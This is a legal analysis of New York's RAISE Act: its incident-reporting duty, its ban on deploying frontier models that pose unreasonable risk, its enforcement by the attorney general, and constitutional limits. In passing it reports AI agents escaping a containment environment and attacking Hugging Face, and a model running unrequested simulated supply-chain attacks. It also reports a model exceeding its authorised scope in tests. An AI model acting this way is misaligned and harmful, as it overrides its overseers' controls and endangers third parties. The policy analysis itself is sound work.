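The remaining requirement was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI could have argued that a test with reduced safeguards revealed little about the models its customers use. But the definition of critical harm included harm from a developer's own use, and these models had escaped from an environment built to contain them and attacked another company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", IBTimes UK reports, and so did Bores in a joint statement with two other legislators.

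According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI found the intrusion into its own systems on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI realised that the two were the same incident. If the 72-hour reporting period began on 19 July, a report would have been due on 22 July. It might have been due earlier, because Axios reports warning signs weeks before the breach, and facts that supported a reasonable belief were enough to start the period.

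The duty would have mattered more for incidents that the public did not know about. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes his claim that the breach "was entirely foreseeable". Under New York's definition, foreseeability mattered only where another person had done the harm, and here no other person had. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations, and the figure of 80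 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

The June 2025 text would have required reports on only some of these events. An agent that once opened a forbidden web page would have acted autonomously, but that is hardly evidence of a greater risk of disaster. An escape after the company had tightened its controls is more serious. The complaint alleges that this happened on 20 September, when an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run, and that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI might have argued that harm during training did not count because print B had removed "creation" from the definition. The state could have replied that a model carrying out tasks in training is in use.

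The rewritten law might not require even the Hugging Face intrusion to be reported. Its "critical safety incident" covers deaths and bodily injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the deception category could cover the intrusion. OpenAI says its models communicated through unauthorised channels, but the state would have to show that they did so deceptively. MultiState's account of the final law describes the new recipient of reports and a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger, but does not mention that far fewer events now qualify.

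## The ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk

The ban is a single sentence in section 1421(2) of the June 2025 text (New York State Senate print), under which a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an ...".

The bill defined critical harm in detail, but it gave "deploy" an unusually wide meaning and did not define "unreasonable risk" at all.

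### Using a model counted as deploying it

The bill defined deploying as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to at least one third party. A company whose engineers used a model in their daily work had therefore deployed it, even if no customer ever saw it. Many readers, including Transformer, the Center for AI Safety and MultiState, described the ban as being about releasing models to the public, and Bores wrote of models that companies could not "release".

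Bores intended the bill to cover internal use. He told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that it would cover internal deployments "in most cases" and that more of the danger was now coming from them. Labenz was worried about a laboratory that lets its staff use an unreleased model with few safeguards and has it run AI experiments, while the public gets a weaker one.

The definition of deployment excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. A company could therefore test an unreleased model's hacking skills, or have it mark another frontier model's answers, without deploying it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind, so the ban would not have applied to that test.

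The exception for development covered only work on "the frontier model", while the exception for evaluation also covered "other frontier models". On a literal reading, a company that used its newest model to write code for that model's successor was deploying it, because the successor was a different model. The company would have argued that legislators cannot have meant to treat the use of an ordinary research tool as deployment. The state could have replied that legislators put "other frontier models" in the evaluation exception, in the same sentence, and left it out of the development exception. If the literal reading is right, the ban covered the use that worried Labenz.

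Making a model available to a single customer outside the company counted as deployment, even in a private trial for one bank. Publishing the weights for anyone to download also counted.

Using a model and making it available also continue over time. If a company began selling access to a model in March and learned in June that the model was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, it would still have been making the model available in July. The bill had no separate duty to withdraw a model, but on this reading the ban would have had the same effect for a service that the developer ran itself. It would have achieved much less for published weights, because a developer cannot recall them.

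### A danger the developer had missed

Like Bores, Transformer tied the ban to the developer's own findings. MultiState described the ban as covering a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk, and the Center for AI Safety wrote that developers must delay a release "if evaluations show" the risk. The clause does not include this condition, though in practice the ban would usually depend on the developer's findings, because the developer judges the risk first and often nobody else does.

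The clause also had no knowledge requirement, so the state would not have had to prove that anyone at the company believed the model was too dangerous. Three subdivisions later, the same section forbade a developer to "knowingly" make false statements about its documents. When legislators include such a word in one clause and omit it from a neighbouring one, courts usually infer that the omission was deliberate.

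The table compares the clause as written with the narrower reading.

| What the developer concluded | What a court concludes | Violation under the clause as written? | Violation if only the developer's judgement counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is unreasonable | The same | Yes | Yes |
| The risk is acceptable, after poor tests | The risk was unreasonable | Yes | No |
| Nothing, because it ran no tests | The risk was unreasonable | Yes | No |
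| The risk is unreasonable, after tests that exaggerated it | The risk was acceptable | No | Yes |

In the interview, Bores compared the ban to making tobacco companies act once they knew that smoking caused lung cancer. That comparison fits only the first row. The second and third rows matter more for safety, because a rule that depended on the developer's own findings would have given the developer a reason not to look for risks.

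A developer would probably not have been liable for a danger that nobody could have found, because courts ordinarily judge reasonableness by what a careful person knew or should have discovered at the time. A company would have had a strong defence if it had tested thoroughly and missed a flaw unknown to the whole field, but a poor one if it had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons.

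### Why a ban as well as safeguards

The developer's safety plan had to describe tests for unreasonable risk, and the developer had to put "appropriate safeguards" against that risk in place. The ban on deployment applied if unreasonable risk remained.

Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a filter that blocks such requests and tests again. If the filter works, selling access may be a reasonable risk. But suppose the testers get around the filter in an afternoon and the company has no better safeguard. The company could argue, perhaps correctly, that it had implemented every safeguard available and that these were "appropriate", but the ban would still have prohibited the release.

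The words "doing so" attach the risk to a particular deployment rather than to the model itself. The company might lawfully have sold access through a service it monitored, yet broken the law by publishing the same model's weights, since anyone could then run the model without the filter. It could also have sold only to a few vetted customers, or released a version trained without the dangerous material.

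The bill required a developer to have a plan describing the tests, to "implement" that plan, and to keep records of any tests that the plan or the section called for, but it did not explicitly order the developer to run the tests. A court would surely have read "implement" to include running them. Even so, passing the tests gave no legal protection, and the bill did not say what result was bad enough to prevent a release.

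### What makes a risk unreasonable

Courts have long decided whether people took unreasonable risks, mostly in accident lawsuits. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to California's vetoed bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is accurate but gives almost no guidance. In practice, judges and juries compare the likelihood and severity of the harm with the burden of avoiding it.

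The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if B was less than P times L.

Labenz gave figures for an AI example. If the COVID pandemic killed 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing something similar means 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, close to what federal agencies use when they weigh safety rules, that is an expected loss of $1 billion. If a $20 million filter would halve the chance, it would save $500 million in expected losses, so a company that left it out would be taking an unreasonable risk. If the chance of a pandemic were only 1 in 10 million, the same filter would save $5 million,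 and leaving it out would be defensible.

Holding the model back is also a precaution, and its burden is the loss of everything the model would have done for its users and its owner. With the filter in place and the higher probability, the remaining expected loss is $500 million. Under Hand's formula, a model worth $10 billion to society could still be deployed. Many people would find that result appalling when the possible loss is 5 million or 10 million lives. Judges do not apply the formula mechanically, and a court could have decided that ordinary commercial benefits do not justify even a small chance of a catastrophe.

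Product law uses a longer list of considerations to decide whether a design is defective. In *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about a circular saw, New York's highest court included the product's usefulness, the likelihood of injury, whether a safer design was available at a reasonable price, and how aware the user would be of the danger. The availability of a safer design is often the central question. For an AI developer, the question would have been whether a better filter, a slower release or a model trained on different data would have reduced the risk while keeping most of the benefit.

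Regulators differ in what they weigh when they assess "unreasonable risk." The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission may make rules against an "unreasonable risk of injury" only if the rules' benefits bear a reasonable relationship to their costs. In 2016, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. Nothing in New York's bill showed which approach its drafters intended. A New York court would probably have started from the state's accident law, which considers both benefits and costs.

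### How California's vetoed bill handled the same ban

The clause has a precedent in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. That bill barred a developer from using a covered model, or making it available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It had the same exceptions as the RAISE Act for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so it covered internal use too.

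| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to assess the model before deployment | Explicit | Only through the safety plan |
| Copies that others had altered | Named in the ban | Not named |
| Harm from information the public could easily get elsewhere | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Guidance for judging a developer's care | Four considerations | None |
| Financial penalty for breaking the ban | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | For any violation |

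The four considerations were the quality of the developer's safety plan, how well the developer had followed it, how it compared with the plans of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. They formally applied to the bill's duty of "reasonable care", not to its ban, and were "relevant but not conclusive". But a judge would very likely have considered them when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

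New York's drafters kept the ban but left these considerations out, which made the bill shorter and its application harder to predict. They could easily have included a list like California's, so developers would know that making a serious plan and following it diligently would count in their favour.

The RAISE Act did not address altered copies of a model, but its definition of "deploy" included making a model available for modification. The state could therefore have argued that publishing a model's weights created whatever risk the foreseeable modifications carried.

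### Was it too vague?

Hedger called such standards "perilously ambiguous", and the AI Alliance called "unreasonable risk" a subjective standard. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition*, written against print A, said developers would face the "near-impossible task" of predicting every hypothetical use of their systems.

A developer had to consider only uses that could cause critical harm, and only to a reasonable standard, so the trade association's complaint misdescribes the duty. Encode pointed out that makers of cars, drugs and aircraft assess risks without identifying all of them. It also argued that "unreasonable risk" is well understood in existing law.

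That is true of the phrase but less true of its application. Drivers know roughly what a careful driver does because courts have decided many cases about careless ones. No court had decided how much testing a careful AI developer does before selling a model. Driving cases also begin with an accident, whereas New York's attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt.

Judges strike down laws that leave people to guess at their meaning, but they are more lenient with civil rules for businesses than with criminal laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that a requirement of knowledge can make a vague law fairer. New York's ban had no such requirement. Adding "knowingly" would have calmed some critics, but it would also have protected companies that avoided finding out about a model's risks.

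When Labenz asked how a developer could know that it was complying, Bores pointed to the reasonable person standard, which leaves some things to judgement, and called this answer "totally unsatisfying". He said he had received about as many comments from people who wanted more detail as from people who wanted less government direction. He took this as a sign that he had the balance roughly right, though it may only show that the two groups disagreed.

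The best support for his approach comes from *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which recommends that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI and move towards specific rules later. It argues that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write good detailed rules, and that such rules soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. However, broad principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

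But the same chapter says that regulators and outside parties should closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and that governments should urgently build up their own expertise. The June 2025 text included the principle but few of these conditions. Print B had removed the outside audits, and the bill created no expert office. The attorney general's staff would have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to deploy, perhaps from a safety plan and a news report.

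### What testing can and cannot establish

Even with a clear legal standard, a judge needs evidence about the risk, and AI testing supplies only part of it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* defends SB 1047 but accepts that a model's capabilities are hard to bring out fully and that good practice is still developing. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it the wrong instructions or tools. Labenz similarly said that somebody else could almost certainly improve the software that testers build around a model. Testing can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model has none.

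Rare events make this worse. To show with 95% confidence that something happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts in which it never happens. Nobody can run repeated trials of a disaster, which depends on who gets access to the model, what else they know, what equipment they have and whether the police notice. In the filter example, the right decision changed when the probability fell from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, and no existing test can distinguish those two probabilities.

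In a civil lawsuit the state has to prove its case, and the bill did not shift the burden of proof to the developer. If the evidence left a judge unable to say whether the risk was reasonable, the developer should have won. Opponents concluded that developers would be liable for failing to measure risks that nobody can measure, but weak tests would have made the ban hard to enforce against a company whose results were ambiguous. The state's strongest cases would have been those where the company's own results were alarming, or where it had skipped tests that its competitors ran.

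In practice, the ban is therefore closer to what Bores and MultiState described than to what the clause allowed. Bores told Labenz that the companies were largely evaluating their own work, with two checks, the reasonableness standard and a yearly outside audit. The bill as passed no longer included the audit requirement, so only the standard remained.

### Delay, and the claim that the state had to approve a model

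In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition objected to "considerable friction and delay" before release and said that the bill might require affirmative approval before a developer could introduce or significantly update a model. No printed version of the bill required such approval. The letter appears to be the one that CCIA says the associations sent on 12 May 2025, a month before the vote.

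The June 2025 text required no licence or waiting period, so a company could have launched its model the same day it published its safety plan. A drug company, by comparison, may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it.

The more serious objection is that a company unsure how a judge would rule will delay releases or release less. Hedger predicted a chilling effect that would delay useful AI in medicine and climate science. The AI Alliance feared a "de facto ban" on large open models. Labenz, who was sympathetic to the bill, imagined Meta in 2026 with a powerful new Llama model that it couldn't convincingly argue was safe to publish, under a law that made publishing it risky.

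Bores did not deny that the ban might stop such a release. He asked whether people believed that any capability, such as detailed help with biological weapons, should stay out of public hands. If so, he said, under the bill a company only had to declare where its own limit was. He doubted that the bill would change what companies did, since no board would want a policy of tolerating 100 deaths. Labenz's expected-value example shows why that is too reassuring. A board that would never choose to kill 100 people could easily accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million without recognizing that the expected number of deaths is the same.

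Opponents offered little evidence on the size of the burden. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, used AI models to estimate that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. AEI saw the wide range as a sign that the law was unpredictable. Even the highest figure is small for a company that has spent $100 million on a training run. But these estimates cover only paperwork, and the larger cost of a ban is the delay to a product. A laboratory that expected to earn $5 million a day from a new model would lose $300 million by waiting two months, and nobody on either side estimated how often the ban would have caused such a wait.

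### Three decisions by developers in 2026

No court applied the ban. Developers made decisions in 2026 of the kind it was meant to govern, but all of them fell outside the few days in March when the June 2025 text was probably in force. The discussion below assumes that the models would have met the bill's computing and cost tests.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

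The ban would not have prevented this change, because training and developing a model did not count as deployment. Anthropic would have had to publish its revised plan if the changes were material. The ban would have mattered later, if the company wanted to sell a model, or use it widely in-house, without safeguards it had once thought necessary. Its own policy could not have authorised such a deployment, and the clause had no exception for a company that was behind its competitors.

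The words "would create" might still have made competition relevant. If a rival already sold an equally capable model with no better safeguards, Anthropic could have argued that a would-be poisoner gains little from a second supplier, so its own release would create little additional risk. A court would have had to distinguish this from the weaker argument that everyone in the industry does the same. Learned Hand rejected that weaker argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where barges sank in a storm after their tugs set out without working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but he held that a whole trade can lag behind what is reasonable.

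The argument about additional risk is sounder, but it would have weakened the ban if courts accepted it easily. Each company could have cited the risk its competitors already posed, so only the first to reach a new capability would have had to hold back. Bores had sponsored the bill to end this kind of race between companies.

A 2026 press release from the California State Senate describes GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI began releasing it with restrictions in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

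OpenAI's label would not have settled the legal question, because the threshold describes what a model can do and the ban concerned the risk of a particular deployment with safeguards in place. A court would have had to consider the public release, the testers' access and OpenAI's own internal use separately.

It would also have had to leave out attacks that human criminals directed with Astra's help, because these counted as critical harm only if they involved a weapon of mass destruction. Bores told Labenz in 2025 that the bill did not require developers to take account of cyber risk, perhaps because "that ship has sailed". That was too sweeping, because a model that carried out attacks without meaningful human intervention could still cause critical harm.

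The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's trials of a pre-release version. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that many other organisations install, so the damage can spread widely. With OpenAI's protective filters switched off, Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

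The state would have relied on the 29.2% figure. OpenAI would have answered that the attacks were simulated with the filters off, and that the public version had them on. That is a good answer for the public release, provided the filters work. It is weaker for any tester or employee who uses the model without them, unless their work counted as evaluation. The report came out more than three weeks after the release began, so a judge could not simply have held it against the original decision, but it would have been relevant to the decision to keep offering the model.

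OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose the restrictions and decided that they were enough. Under this clause of the June 2025 text, the attorney general could have asked a court to find them inadequate.

**GPT-6.1 Astra.** Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the case Bores had in mind, in which a company's own tests find a problem and the company holds the model back. OpenAI did so though no New York law required it to.

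The ban might not have required it to. A model that often opens files it should leave alone is unreliable, and a business customer would be right to refuse it, but that falls far short of an unreasonable risk of a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The state would have needed evidence of what the model did when it exceeded its authority and how much it could access.

The clause would have made a difference if OpenAI had changed its mind. A company that shelves a model voluntarily can release it a month later because a competitor has launched something better. If the risk was unreasonable, the ban would have lasted as long as the risk did. It would also have covered employees' continued use of the shelved model for everyday work, which a decision against public release does not restrict.

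### What the rewrite kept

The rewritten law has no ban on deploying a model because of its risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the signing memo, in which Governor Hochul calls the agreed changes "certain clarifications". That description is misleading for the deployment ban, which the amendment repealed.

Labenz had suggested something similar in the spring of 2025. He asked Bores whether the bill could require a plan and be less strict about what was reasonable afterwards. Bores replied that the text was already the result of many compromises.

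In the New York State Assembly print of the rewrite, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company's own use no longer counts as deployment, though other provisions cover it. A large developer's published framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the two agree on another schedule.

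A developer can also be penalised for breaking its own framework, so the framework can work as a ban the company sets for itself. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives beginners serious help with pathogens, releasing one is a violation. A company that promises only to "consider" the matter complies by considering it, even if it then releases the model. The company may also change the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's February change would have been lawful on those terms, and so would a release that relied on it.

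The rewrite's one prohibition on operating bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the new office's costs. This is closer to a licence than anything in the June 2025 text, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not whether the model is safe.

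## Enforcement by the Attorney General, inside and outside New York

The June 2025 text left enforcement to New York's elected attorney general alone. The attorney general would have learned of most violations from documents that developers submitted, and would have had to investigate to learn more. A judge would have decided whether a developer had broken the law.

### What the state would have known

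A large developer had to send the state the published, redacted copy of its safety and security protocol. The attorney general could then ask for access to the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required, according to the New York State Senate print. The attorney general did not have to give a reason, open a formal investigation or get a court order. But the bill set no deadline for granting access, and "access" may mean less than a copy. The preceding clause required developers to "transmit a copy" of the redacted version, so a company could have insisted that officials read the fuller one at its offices.

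Developers had to keep detailed records of their tests and results, but the right of access covered only the protocol, and no other clause required them to hand over the records. The protocol would have shown the attorney general how a company planned to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but not what the company found.

Incident reports, due within 72 hours, could also contain little detail. A company could have met the requirement with a notice that someone had copied a model's weights on 3 May and a sentence on why that raised the risk of critical harm. The bill did not require a fuller account later. Officials would have learned from the notice which company to call and what to ask about.

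A developer that hid an incident, or thought the act did not cover it, would not have reported it to the state. The state would then have depended on researchers, journalists and employees to learn of it. In September 2026, Attorney General Letitia James asked people who work for AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. She needed no new law to do this and could have done it in 2025.

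### From suspicion to lawsuit

The bill gave the attorney general no new power to investigate, but the office already had a strong one. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets it go to court against a business that commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and issue subpoenas for documents or testimony. *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) traces the provision to 1956 and notes its recent use against nursing homes and debt relief companies. The provision became famous when James used it to sue Donald Trump.

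Justia's *§ 63. General duties* (2010), a copy of the state code, defines "repeated" to include any conduct that affects more than one person, so a single unlawful release to a million customers could qualify. The attorney general may apply to a court on five days' notice, and the court may order the business to compensate victims. The RAISE Act's own penalties, by contrast, would have gone to the state.

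The June 2025 text did not mention section 63(12), but repeated violations would probably still have fallen under it. "Illegal acts" naturally includes breaches of any statute, and the bill stated that its enforcement section "does not limit the application of other laws". A developer could have argued that legislators who wanted section 63(12) to apply would have said so, as they did in other laws. One article of the same General Business Law, on the New York State Senate website, treats anyone who repeatedly violates it as having engaged in persistent illegality under that section.

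A single late report might not have counted as repeated illegality, but the attorney general could have sued over it directly under the act. Each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath, so the state could still have obtained the internal records, but only after suing.

California's case against OpenAI shows how such an investigation can proceed, although it rests on different laws. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September, he announced an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its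 AI models*). Bonta sued on 16 November.

The table sets out what New York would have needed for each kind of case.

| Suspected violation | What the attorney general could see early on | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No published protocol | The developer's website | Proof that the developer met the computing and cost tests |
| Late incident report | The report and its date | When staff first had good reason to believe there had been an incident |
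| False statement in the protocol | The public copy and the fuller one | Proof that the developer knew it was false |
| Inadequate safeguards | The protocol's description of them | Test results, and expert evidence about what was appropriate |
| Deployment despite an unreasonable risk | The model's public behaviour | Test results, and proof that the risk was unreasonable |

A late report is much easier to prove than an unreasonable risk, because the evidence is a date and a few internal messages. The state's first cases would probably have been about late reports. Those cases would also have given its lawyers a reason to demand the records they needed for harder cases.

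Many investigations end without a trial. Under section 63(15), the attorney general may accept a company's written promise to stop an unlawful practice instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, a court in a later lawsuit treats the breach as proof of a violation unless the company can rebut it. A developer might have agreed to add a filter, delay a product or hire an outside monitor. The attorney general could therefore have negotiated with individual developers for the kind of outside check that print B had removed from the bill.

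### What a court could order

If the state won, the judge could impose a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one. The judge could also grant an injunction or a declaration of what the law requires. A declaration would have been a good way to settle the many doubtful questions about coverage. For example, a company that had spent over $100 million extending someone else's free model could have learned whether it was a large developer without first paying a fine.

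An order to stop offering a model could easily have cost more than the fine. If a laboratory earned $5 million a day from its best model and a court took that model off the market everywhere, the lost revenue would pass $10 million on the third day and $30 million on the seventh. If the order covered only New York, and the state brought in 8% of the revenue, roughly its share of the American economy, the laboratory would lose $400,000 a day, reaching $10 million after 25 days. Customers who switched to a competitor might not come back.

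The state could have asked for a temporary order before trial. Courts usually grant one only if the side asking is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and would lose more without the order than the other side would lose under it. Mass death is plainly harm that money cannot repair. The developer would have replied that hospitals and businesses relied on its product, and a cautious judge might have preferred a narrower order, such as one that kept the model on sale but required a stronger filter or identity checks. An order would have achieved little once the developer had published the model's weights.

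Under the June 2025 text, the attorney general could have acted before a disaster, because breaching any of the developer's duties was itself a violation. State attorneys general have mostly relied on consumer protection laws in AI cases, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Those laws suit cases where a company misleads people. Bonta's complaint, for example, accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims as well as of endangering the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. Consumer protection laws are less suited to a company that openly admits its model is dangerous and sells it anyway, but the RAISE Act's deployment ban would have applied to that company too.

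### What the bill left out

The attorney general could not make binding rules under the act. The office could have published its opinion on what makes a good protocol, but neither developers nor judges would have had to follow it. The bill also created no specialist office, required no audits and provided no money. Enforcement would probably have fallen to the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, alongside its other cases.

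The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services received the same protocols and incident reports as the attorney general but could not sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips listed it beside the attorney general under "Enforcement", which overstated its role. The division would probably have used the documents for practical purposes, such as warning hospitals if someone stole the weights of a model that could help make pathogens. If it had concluded that a developer was breaking the law, it would have had to persuade the attorney general to act.

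Fisher Phillips also expected state enforcement to be aggressive, and James has since shown interest in such enforcement. On 17 November 2026 she announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the rewritten act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). But the announcement came 17 months after the legislature's vote, and she was still hiring the unit's lawyers. A similar unit might have existed under the June 2025 text, but that text did not guarantee one.

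The 2026 rewrite requires less of developers but gives New York much more capacity to enforce the law, including more expert staff. Alston & Bird notes that the Department of Financial Services can issue rules under the rewrite and charge developers fees. The department's new office, DIGIT, will review developers' safety frameworks with help from a research centre at Binghamton University, for which the state announced $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

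The June 2025 text did not let victims, competitors or employees sue a developer for violating it. If the attorney general decided that a case was too expensive or too uncertain, nobody else could bring it. This protected developers from many weak claims, but it made enforcement depend on one office's budget and priorities.

The bill stated that its duties were "cumulative" with those in other laws and did not limit existing remedies. Someone injured in an attack that a chatbot had helped to plan could still have sued the developer for negligence, and could have tried to use the published protocol as evidence. A jury might have been persuaded if, for example, the protocol promised a filter that the company had switched off. The company would have objected that this was in effect a private lawsuit under the act. That objection has some force where the only fault alleged is a breach of the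 act, but much less where the company was careless by ordinary standards.

### Did the attorney general have too much discretion?

Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. It argues that legislators should have supplied examples, measurements or probability thresholds, and that without them state agencies would set the real policy with little public input.

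The article gets several parts of the bill wrong. It lists fines of $5 million to $15 million, describes a yearly independent review that print B had removed, and puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100. It also suggests that interested groups might comment when agencies make rules, although the bill gave no agency rulemaking power.

The attorney general could accuse a developer of taking an unreasonable risk, but a judge would decide whether it had, after hearing the developer's evidence. Higher courts could overturn that decision. An agency with rule-making power has more discretion, because courts often defer to its expertise.

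But a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit must consider what the attorney general might allege as well as what a court would hold. A subpoena costs money to answer, an investigation can frighten investors and customers, and a vague standard makes it harder for the company's lawyers to promise that it would win. The company may therefore settle on terms that no court would have imposed. If most cases ended that way, the attorney general's view of what risk is reasonable would matter a great deal, and there would be few judgments to correct it.

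The Reason Foundation is also right that legislators left the hardest question for someone else to decide. But they could take that decision back at any time, and they rewrote the whole article less than a year after passing it.

### Which models had a connection to New York

Section 1424 applied the article only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Coverage therefore depended on the model's connection to the state, wherever the company was based. A San Francisco company was covered if its chatbot was available in Brooklyn. A company that sold nothing in New York was also covered if its engineers in Manhattan wrote part of the training code, because it had developed the model partly in the state.

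A model that a company built and used only in California would have been outside the act, however dangerous it was. This weakened the coverage of internal use that Bores had wanted, since a company could have kept its most powerful unreleased model away from its New York staff. Open models were harder to keep outside the act, because once a developer publishes weights, somebody in New York will almost certainly run them, even if the licence forbids it.

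The 2026 rewrite keeps the same geographical wording, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Once a model had a connection to New York, the ban on deploying it had no geographical limit of its own. Suppose a company sold a well-protected version of a model in New York and an unprotected version of the same model to a customer in Texas. Because the model was partly deployed in New York, the Texas sale would have violated the ban on a literal reading if it created an unreasonable risk. New York's courts presume that the state's laws do not govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly says so, and a judge would probably have used that presumption to confine the ban to deployments that threatened New York. That could still have included the Texas sale, because an engineered disease that started in Texas might well threaten New York.

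### The constitutional limit on burdening other states' trade

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not unduly burden that trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly targets protectionism, such as a rule that makes out-of-state milk more expensive to protect local farmers.

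The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in spaces too small to turn around in. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. They argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, as NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains. The Court noted that nearly every state law has some effect beyond the state's borders.

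The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down even a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices split on this point:

- Three, including Justice Gorsuch, thought that judges could not sensibly weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections.
- Justice Barrett, one of those three, nevertheless thought that the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.
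- Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought that judges could do such weighing but that the farmers had not alleged a large enough burden.
- The remaining four would have let that part of the case continue.

California won five to four, but six justices still accepted the *Pike* balancing test, and five thought the alleged burden was substantial. A challenger to New York's law could therefore have used that test, but not the broader rule.

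The RAISE Act was neutral in form, because a developer in Albany had the same duties as one in San Francisco. Almost all the cost would have fallen on companies based outside New York, but the same was true of California's pork law and out-of-state producers. An article on Mondaq sets out the argument that New York's standards would in effect control how a developer manages its model worldwide, because it trains one model for every market. Pork producers made much the same complaint about their supply chains. New York also had a stronger local interest than California did, because a biological attack could kill New Yorkers, whereas California's law mostly affected the treatment of pigs in other states.

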